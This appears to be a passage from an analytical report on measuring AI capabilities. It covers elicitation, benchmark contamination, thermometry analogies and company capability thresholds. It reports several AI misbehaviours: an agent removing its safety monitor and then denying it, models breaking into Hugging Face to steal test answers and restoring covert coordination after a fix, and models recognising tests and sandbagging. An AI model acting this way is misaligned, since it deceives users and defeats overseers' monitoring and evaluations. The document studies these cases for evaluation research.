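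Their argument is weaker when they compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage doesn't predict what the actor will do at home. Park and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2023, arguing that even if models only play roles, they can learn deceptive ones, sometimes unexpectedly, and those roles can do harm. The comparison also depends on everyone knowing that the model is playing a role. A model that plays a crooked accountant while handling a company's real accounts will produce false accounts.

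MASK avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe. It reports rates over many examples instead of striking cases, and its neutral questions serve as a control. But it measures a tendency to lie only under the kinds of pressure its writers thought of. Voudouris and colleagues make this objection to adversarial testing in general, because such tests can't distinguish what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would reliably do elsewhere. MASK would come closer to measuring a propensity if it varied the strength of the pressure, for example from a hint of disappointment to the loss of a contract, and recorded how the lie rate changed.

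Neither MASK nor the sandbagging study measures how good a model is at deceiving people. Nobody has to believe the lies in MASK, so a clumsy lie counts as much as a convincing one. Games measure this skill better. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding, even though they had money or pride at stake and good reason to suspect a bluff. Such games reveal little about a tendency to deceive, however, because bluffing is part of playing them.

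### An agent's false denial

A case from October 2026 arose outside a contrived scenario. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent that was moving a program removed the program's safety monitor to make the code match a reference version, then told the user it had not.

The statement was false, but that doesn't show whether the agent believed it. OpenAI found that the agent had considered whether to keep the monitoring and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The agent therefore had the relevant information at one point, but by the time it answered, it may have lost track of the change or regarded it as matching the reference version rather than removing anything.

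The agent's aim is just as unclear. It may have answered as it did to keep the monitor off, to get the work accepted, or because reports of finished work usually say nothing important is missing. OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company was still trying to determine whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, and that it had no "satisfying explanation". Overzealousness explains the removal better than the denial, because an instruction to copy a reference version is a reason to take the monitor out but not to say that it is still there.

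Neither definition settles whether this was deception. The behavioural definition requires a pattern. OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, but doing that is not the same as denying it. The causal definition requires knowing what the agent believed and what it would have said if the user had been certain to accept the work.

OpenAI could test some of this by rerunning the conversation many times from just before the user's question. It could first ask the agent, in neutral terms, to list everything it had removed. If the monitor appeared on the list, the agent had the information, much as in the second step of MASK. OpenAI could then run a version in which the agent had removed a colour theme instead of a monitor, similar to the dessert experiment, and ask about that. An agent that denied both removals equally often would probably be a careless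 reporter. One that mainly denied removing monitors, and did so more often when the user seemed likely to object, would look much more like a deceiver by the causal definition.

OpenAI says it is developing evaluations for a tendency to evade monitoring. The result would affect what the company needs to fix. A program that compares the agent's reports with the record of its changes would catch most errors caused by careless reporting, but if the agent is hiding what it has removed, it might remove this monitor too.

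## When the test conditions change the score

In a lift that accelerates upward at 2 m/s², a scale reads 826 newtons for a 70-kilogram passenger, which is 140 more than the pull of gravity. Anyone who knows the acceleration can recover the pull by multiplying the reading by 9.8/11.8, which gives 686 newtons. The same factor works for any mass. Someone outside the lift can find the acceleration by timing the lift against marks on the shaft wall.

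A similar correction would be useful for capability scores. If a system completes 40 percent of a set of tasks, people may want to know what it would have scored with more time, better tools or tasks it had never seen. Nobody can yet calculate this, and recent measurements show why.

### Elicitation and computing budgets

Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can on a test, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and evaluators usually stop it after a fixed number. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They also let the models submit new answers up to 999 times. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

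| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase in budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
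| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

Scores on the programming benchmarks may have risen little because their budgets grew little. But the HealthBench budget grew 625-fold for almost no gain, so no general rule about points per extra token fits these results. A separate correction for each benchmark would not work well either. The margins that McFadyen and colleagues give for the two largest gains, 11.0 and 10.4 points, are nearly as large as the gains. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems, so each was worth more than eight points.

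On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when the testers told it whether it was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Such feedback would be unfair help in an exam, but someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether the attempt worked. A cyberattack test without feedback could therefore understate the danger.

McFadyen and colleagues use a generous scoring rule that credits a run if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Under this rule a larger budget cannot lower a score, although other researchers have found that longer runs sometimes lower performance. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

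Under a strict operational definition, FrontierMath tests with budgets of one million and ten million tokens measure two different properties, so the lower score is not an error. On the dispositional account, the model's ability was the same in both tests and the smaller budget gave too low a reading. McFadyen and colleagues lean towards this account when they warn that a low score may reflect the set-up rather than the model's underlying capability. They recommend reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets, which suits both views. The curve also shows that whether a score is an error depends on the user's budget. A score from a small budget is too low as an estimate of what a rich government could do with the model, but it may be accurate for a teenager with ten dollars.

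### What METR's guidelines assume

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are meant to measure the capabilities a model would probably show after a plausible amount of further training and tool-building, rather than only its current score. A thief or an employee could train the model further, and users of a popular product will try many prompts. A developer might also have altered the model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the relevant abilities.

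Under the guidelines, an evaluator does some basic elicitation and then examines the remaining failures. A failure is "spurious" if the model refused on ethical grounds or a bug cut off its instructions. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure is "real" if the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and it still counts as a failure as long as the evaluator has tried to fix such failures on a separate set of practice tasks. Some failures involve trade-offs. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry may cause mistakes on other tasks.

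If the capability is the score, counting a failed run as a success makes no sense, because the model did not do the task. An operationalist could reply that the capability is the score at the end of METR's whole procedure, including the reclassified runs. But evaluators must decide which failures to reclassify by asking whether each failure has anything to do with the model's underlying capability. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests that another team test this declaration by trying to find one. If each procedure defined its own capability, a higher score from the second team could not show that the first score was too low.

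METR's assumption is about a disposition, meaning what the model would do if somebody put a certain amount of work into it. This need not be a hidden quantity inside the model. METR had not tried the full method when it published the guidelines, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In particular, it had not confirmed that spurious and real failures respond differently to attempts to fix them.

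One of its suggestions is similar to calibrating a scale with a known weight. Researchers can train a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. An evaluator without the password tries to elicit the ability, and the researchers compare the result with the unlocked score. This tests the elicitation procedure against a known answer, although an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to elicit than one hidden for some other reason.

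### Questions that leak into training

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source programs, which a model has to fix without seeing the tests that will check its work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recall the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

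Leaked answers raise scores, but the benchmark also had faults that lower them. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected many correct solutions. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers might be unable to score much above 84 percent. The best reported score was 80.9 percent.

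A model that has memorized the answer can pass a faulty test, so the two errors do not simply cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the program's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. That doesn't prove that the rise came from memorization, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. Removing the effect of the leak would require knowing which problems each model could have solved without it.

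A strict operationalist would say that a model that has seen the answers takes a different test from one that has not, so their scores measure different properties. This is a good reason not to rank the models by those scores, but it doesn't justify calling either score too high. OpenAI does call such scores too high when it writes that improvements no longer reflect real programming ability.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after a later audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1 percent, although the best models had scored 80.3 percent. If the reviewers are right, those models passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 percent of the benchmark. Some tests were weak enough for incomplete solutions to pass, but reviewers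 gave this as the main fault for only 9.4 percent of the tasks. The models must therefore have passed other broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement.

Larger computing budgets added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but the audit complicates this result. If many of the remaining failures were on broken tasks, extra tokens could not have helped much, and the small gain may be due more to flaws in the benchmark than to the models' limits.

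### Unintended success and recognised tests

CSIS reports that there were warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to get solutions to the test they were taking. Weeks before the attack, according to one timeline, models in training had cheated together on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weakness and resumed training, but the models restored their means of communication within days.

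For a strict operationalist, if the procedure is only to compare the models' answers with the correct ones, the score is valid even though it includes stolen solutions. If the procedure also requires the models to stay in the test environment, nobody carried it out, so there is no score. On the dispositional account, the score is wrong. We know which way to correct the reading of the scale in the lift, but the direction of the error in this score depends on the property being measured. A score that includes stolen solutions is too high as a measure of the ability to solve the set problems, and may be too low as a measure of the ability to attack real computers.

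A system that recognises a test presents a harder problem. Suppose it completes 10 percent of some hazardous tasks when they look like a test and 60 percent when they look like ordinary work. On the strict operational view, these are two properties, each measured correctly. On the dispositional view, the 10 percent is too low because the signs of a test suppress the capability, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. But to correct the score, evaluators need the 60 percent, which is the figure they wanted in the first place.

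Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a laboratory test. Researchers discovered this by using portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Both tests measured the same exhaust fumes, so the results were easy to compare. An AI developer can likewise study a system in ordinary use, but users seldom ask for the most dangerous tasks.

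### An argument from the missing law

These examples suggest an argument about the comparison with weight. It is an inference from the two fields, not a claim that physicists or AI researchers make:

1. Physicists can measure the pull of gravity and the force on a support independently.
2. A known law links the two forces.
3. The choice of which force to call "weight" therefore costs little.
4. Nobody knows a similar law that links a system's score under one set of conditions with what it would do under others.
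5. The choice between defining a capability by its score and treating the score as evidence therefore affects what people believe about the system.

An astronaut's scale reading and the pull of gravity calculated with the bouncing chair both rely on Newton's laws. The claim that they are measured independently is still true in the sense that matters, because neither method uses the other's result.

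The lift formula, though a known law, fails for a floating swimmer unless physicists add the push of the water. They can do this because they have a theory of which forces act on a swimmer, not just a formula. AI evaluators have no such theory, as Voudouris and colleagues admit, which makes the contrast with physics greater. Perrier likewise finds that AI measurement lacks the formal foundations that physics and psychology have.

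In physics, the choice of definition for "weight" can confuse pupils, but it otherwise does little harm. Someone who knows the physics will predict the same motion whichever definition they use.

Evaluators might not need a universal law to correct scores for test conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a measuring rod, whose length changes with temperature. Steel and brass expand by different amounts, so a surveyor looks up the figure for the rod's material and corrects the measurement. Evaluators could compile a similar table of how much each model gains from a larger budget on each benchmark. The table would be useful, but one model's gain may not apply to its successor the way the figure for steel applies to the next steel rod. It is even less clear what the table would list for a model that has read some of the answers.

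Two evaluators who know all the scores and test conditions can define capability differently and still make the same predictions. For example, an evaluator who equates capability with the score can learn from experience that larger budgets usually raise scores, and expect the next increase to do the same. This evaluator can also talk about error without believing in hidden true values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that accuracy can also mean how closely the values people can reasonably assign to a quantity agree with one another.

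The definition matters more when people pass on a result without its conditions. "The astronaut weighs nothing" will not mislead a physicist, who can work out the pull of gravity from the height of the orbit and the astronaut's mass. "The system lacks this capability" may mean that it failed with one million tokens, or that it would fail however hard anyone tried. Even a reader who knows that the speaker meant the test score can't use it to work out how the system would do under other conditions. Because no law converts one claim into the other, people who confuse the two definitions can form false beliefs about what the system will do, not just about what to call it.

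### Temperature as a better comparison

Physicists already had Newton's laws when they began to argue about the word "weight". AI evaluators are in a position much closer to that of people who measured temperature in the eighteenth century, who had instruments but no settled theory of heat. Among AI researchers, Voudouris and colleagues make this comparison themselves. They point out that early work on thermometers relied on false theories but still made progress because the researchers stated their assumptions and could revise them.

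Three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, each read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions in between. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which is right, we need to know how each liquid expands as the temperature rises, but to measure that we need a thermometer that is right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A strict operationalist avoids it by accepting three kinds of temperature, one for each liquid.

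In 1772 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc compared thermometers filled with different liquids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to give a temperature halfway between them. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the thermometers should have read 40. The mercury thermometer came closest at 38.6, while the alcohol one read 33.7 and the water one 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

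In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers did not, because the glass also expands, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

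Regnault's test requires very little theory. It assumes only that a real property has a single value in a given situation, so a type of instrument that gives several values in the same situation can't be reliable. The test can't show that a consistent type is correct. According to NYU's notes, Regnault had not established that air expands evenly with temperature. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees at about 320°C.

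AI evaluators could use the same test by building several sets of tasks to one specification and checking whether a system gets about the same result on each. METR did a rough version of this when it changed its test suite, although it meant to improve the suite rather than duplicate it. The change raised GPT-5's time horizon by more than half, which is proportionally much larger than the disagreement of 6.5 degrees at 350 that led Regnault to give up on mercury thermometers.

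Regnault's test also requires deciding which conditions should not affect the result. Nobody thinks that the glass of a thermometer affects how hot an oil bath is, so a reading that depends on the glass must be faulty. Similarly, the wording of an arithmetic question should not affect a measure of arithmetic ability. A token budget is different, because how much a system can do with limited resources may be part of what people want to know.

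### Improving the concept and the instrument together

Scientists had to learn more about boiling before they could use it to mark a fixed point on a thermometer. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually found that the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, gave a more reliable fixed point than the water itself. METR advises trying an evaluation procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. This would provide a rough fixed point of the same kind.

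Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard using what they learned. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined absolute temperature in terms of an ideal heat engine, so that it did not depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody can build such an engine, so physicists still needed gas thermometers, and real gases deviate slightly from an ideal gas.

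According to NYU's notes, Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by first treating an air thermometer's reading as the absolute temperature. They used it to estimate how far real air departs from an ideal gas, then corrected the thermometer and could repeat the calculation with the corrected reading. This is circular, but not viciously so, because the initial error is small. Thomson and James Joule had put the correction at about 0.4 degrees at 300°C. Chang adds that one has to check whether the corrections shrink with each round and whether thermometers with different gases end up agreeing.

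Thermometry therefore acquired the correction law it had lacked, which is a reason not to define capabilities by their scores just because evaluators have no such law today. Meanwhile, it is still useful to name the instrument, as operationalists do. People could honestly report "fifty degrees by mercury" before anyone knew the right scale, and evaluators can likewise report that an AI system scored "40 percent with one million tokens."

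*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends the same kind of gradual improvement for AI tests and gives road safety as an example. The car industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes and later also measured how well cars protect people in a crash. The new instruments came with a new idea of what to measure. The same could happen if evaluators replaced "autonomy" with several narrower properties.

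Progress in measuring capabilities will probably be slower than it was for temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different values for how much hotter one bath was than another, but they ranked the baths in the same order, whereas two capability tests can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Unlike a bath, an AI system can also look up the answers or react to signs that it is being tested.

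Water also has the advantage of staying the same. The Royal Society appointed a committee to improve thermometers in 1776, and Callendar and Le Chatelier published their correction 111 years later. But the six models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the main benchmarks came out within ten months of each other. A budget correction based on the oldest models' FrontierMath results would probably have been too small for the newest.

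## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

AI companies have to decide within weeks whether a new model needs tighter security or should stay unreleased, so they can't wait for a scientific law that corrects test scores. Many use capability thresholds to make these decisions. If a company promises extra safeguards once a model can do a researcher's job, someone has to judge whether a given model can. The company may have promised to act on a test score, or on an ability that the score only indicates.

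### What the companies have written

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for AI systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling in the pace of AI progress that Cotra summarised. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in an ordinary year, a year at double the pace brings two years' worth of gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

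The policy specifies no test for either route. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to argue in writing that the risk is low, using whatever evidence they have. Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries call such a document a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a model can rest on the model's inability to do harm or on the safeguards around it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

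OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls this level vague and points out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. OpenAI sets indicator scores for its automated tests in advance. If a model reaches one, OpenAI examines it more closely, which can include having experts try to misuse it, and a group of company leaders then recommends safeguards. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

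According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework counts a capability as risk-relevant only if the danger is measurable as well as plausible, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI therefore put autonomous replication, among others, in a research category without thresholds. This is a mild form of Bridgman's rule, because OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that can be measured but does not equate a capability with its measurement.

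Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds, and reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical capability level.

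### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The main criterion is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition is in words. It is also relative, so a model can lose its high-impact capabilities without changing if better models appear.

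Article 51 gives two ways to classify a model. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities according to appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, level of autonomy and how many people and businesses use it. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score.

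The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, although users would probably notice no difference.

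Compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the model's capabilities, but a developer can calculate it before training begins. A developer may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the figure. The law therefore treats compute as evidence of high-impact capability rather than as its definition.

The 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and described in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers largely choose the tests themselves. Companies and the law influenced each other. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the European rules and for laws in California and New York.

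| Text | Example | Evidence | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A written case using tests, staff opinion and trends in progress | In words, indicated by tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to cyberattacks | Tests with indicator scores, then expert examination | In words, indicated by tests |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with cyberattacks that adds severe harm | Early-warning tests, then judgement | In words, indicated by tests |
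| EU AI Act, 2024 | Matching the most advanced models | Benchmarks, a Commission decision, or a presumption from compute | Mixed |

### Why anyone would want a named test

A threshold such as "60 percent on these tasks" would be easier to enforce than any of these. Anyone with the tasks could check the result. The company's staff, its rivals and the government would know in advance what would trigger the safeguards. A manager who wanted to launch a product soon would also find it hard to argue that a model scoring 63 percent had not crossed the threshold.

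That last advantage matters most, because the companies judge their own models. GovAI reports that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The value of such a promise depends on who decides what the level is, and when. Anthropic concedes a version of this problem in its current policy, writing that requiring arguments instead of fixed tests allows flexibility, but that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

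Definitions in words do shift. The automated-research threshold of February 2026 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and chose faster progress. In July it considered a case in which progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the usual ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since 9 is 3 × 3, but progress is no faster than in earlier years. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating.

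The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic was changing a rule that applies to itself, and the change makes the threshold harder to reach. There is no sign that Anthropic used the change to escape its obligations, and four months later it announced that it had met the threshold anyway.

### Why the companies avoid one

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any score that carries a reward or a penalty. Developers normally want high scores, but they have a reason to want low ones on a test for dangerous capabilities, and they could get them by training the model to fail those particular tasks. Even a team that honestly tries to make a model safer, if it checks its progress with the threshold test, will tend to keep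 changes that lower the score, whether or not they reduce the danger.

Anthropic gave different reasons when it stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024. It said such tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also said its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one in advance had become impractical.

Thresholds based on test scores also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved nearly all the hacking problems in the Cybench benchmark within 30 attempts each. Anthropic concluded in the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. A threshold of, say, 90 percent on Cybench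 would still have been checkable and known in advance, but every strong model would now be above it, including some far more dangerous than others.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the score of 0.613

A saturated test figured in a decision about whether the same model, Opus 4.6, had crossed a formal threshold. At that time Anthropic's policy required extra measures for a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. One of the tests was a suite of research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's staff had worked on. The suite's designer judged that a score of 0.6 would correspond to an entry-level researcher and that any lower score would rule the capability out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also came close to the maximum on most tasks in a second internal suite.

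Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. In the published result, none of the 16 thought this more likely than not. They had found the model could not manage an ambiguous task by itself for a week and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

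METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives reasons to distrust this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

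Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though one of them never directly answered the question. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. Still, because Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, it could correct answers that were too high but would have missed an employee who had wrongly ticked "unlikely".

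METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the report inadequate to establish that. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a field of research. Anthropic could not have had the second piece of evidence on the day of release. METR also objected to the threshold itself, because research might speed up enormously without being fully automated, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

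### Whether the threshold had been the score

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, takes the view that Anthropic set a threshold and then ignored it. It argues that if a developer has several tests for a property and a model does extremely well on all of them, the developer should presume that the model has the property, or should have built better tests.

The answer depends on what the line was for. Anthropic called its tests "rule-out" evaluations, and the argument behind them runs roughly like this:

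1. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would score at least 0.6.
2. This model scores less than 0.6.
3. Therefore it can't do the job.

With a score of 0.613, the second step fails, so the conclusion no longer follows. The opposite conclusion doesn't follow either, because a model might score 0.6 on short, well-defined tasks and still be very bad at the rest of the job. The score was therefore never the threshold itself. Anthropic's system card likewise describes the tests as early proxies and denies that the threshold just means being able to do most of a new researcher's short tasks.

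The critic is still right that a test that can clear a model but never count against it can only help the developer. Anthropic's policy at the time did not allow this, since it required a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Under that rule, a model that reaches 0.6 has not been shown to be dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe. The developer then needs another argument, and the survey was a poor replacement for the test.

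After the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, meeting the standard that applied above the threshold, so as not to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It already had the security measures that the threshold required. Anthropic was therefore taking the main precautions whether or not Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and much less depended on the judgment of the 16 employees.

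Anthropic came closest to defining a threshold by a test in 2023, when its first policy specified placeholder tasks for autonomy. Even then, the tasks were a proxy for a capability. Anthropic replaced them before it had changed the policy, and defended the new ones as a stronger assessment of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Like METR when it enlarged its test suite, Anthropic was judging the tasks by a standard separate from the tasks themselves.

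### Thresholds after the tests run out

During 2026, testimony replaced much of the testing. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. For the next version of Mythos, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on tasks that a computer can check. It based this judgment mainly on one task, in which models compete to train a small language model quickly, and again on a questionnaire and an interview.

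These sources can be good evidence, since Anthropic's staff see the model at work every day. But Anthropic chooses what to share, and readers can't repeat the interviews themselves.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

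A named test could not have led to that decision, because tests measure only models that already exist. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the speed-up is already over. A threshold defined in words let Anthropic act on a forecast, which is an advantage if the danger can grow quickly. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen.

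METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, just below the threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. If the threshold applied to the calculated figure, 1.97 would have shown that they had not. The researchers disagreed because they took 1.97 as an uncertain estimate of how much research had actually sped up.

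### Scales approved for trade

Like AI companies, shopkeepers have an interest in what their instruments show, and the law has regulated them for much longer. AI companies and regulators do not appeal to trade scales, but the comparison suggests a way to keep the advantages of a fixed test without defining a capability by it.

Many countries base their rules for scales on R 76, a recommendation of the International Organization of Legal Metrology. When an inspector first checks a shop scale that weighs up to 15 kilograms in steps of 5 grams, it may be wrong by up to 2.5 grams for loads up to 2.5 kilograms, 5 grams for loads up to 10 kilograms, and 7.5 grams above that. The rules also cover loads near the edge of the pan, a tilted scale and changes in temperature. If someone puts 40 kilograms on the scale, it must not display a weight. A saturated benchmark has no such safeguard and shows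 100 percent for any model that is good enough.

So the law fixes the procedure in great detail, rather as Galili and Tseitlin do for standard weighing. It does not define a kilogram as whatever an approved scale displays, or the permitted errors would make no sense. The inspector finds the error by putting known weights on the pan, and the weights' own errors may be no more than a third of the error allowed to the scale. Laboratories check those weights against better ones, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram, which since 2019 has rested on a constant of nature. (Trade scales are meant to show mass, so this works whichever force one calls weight.)

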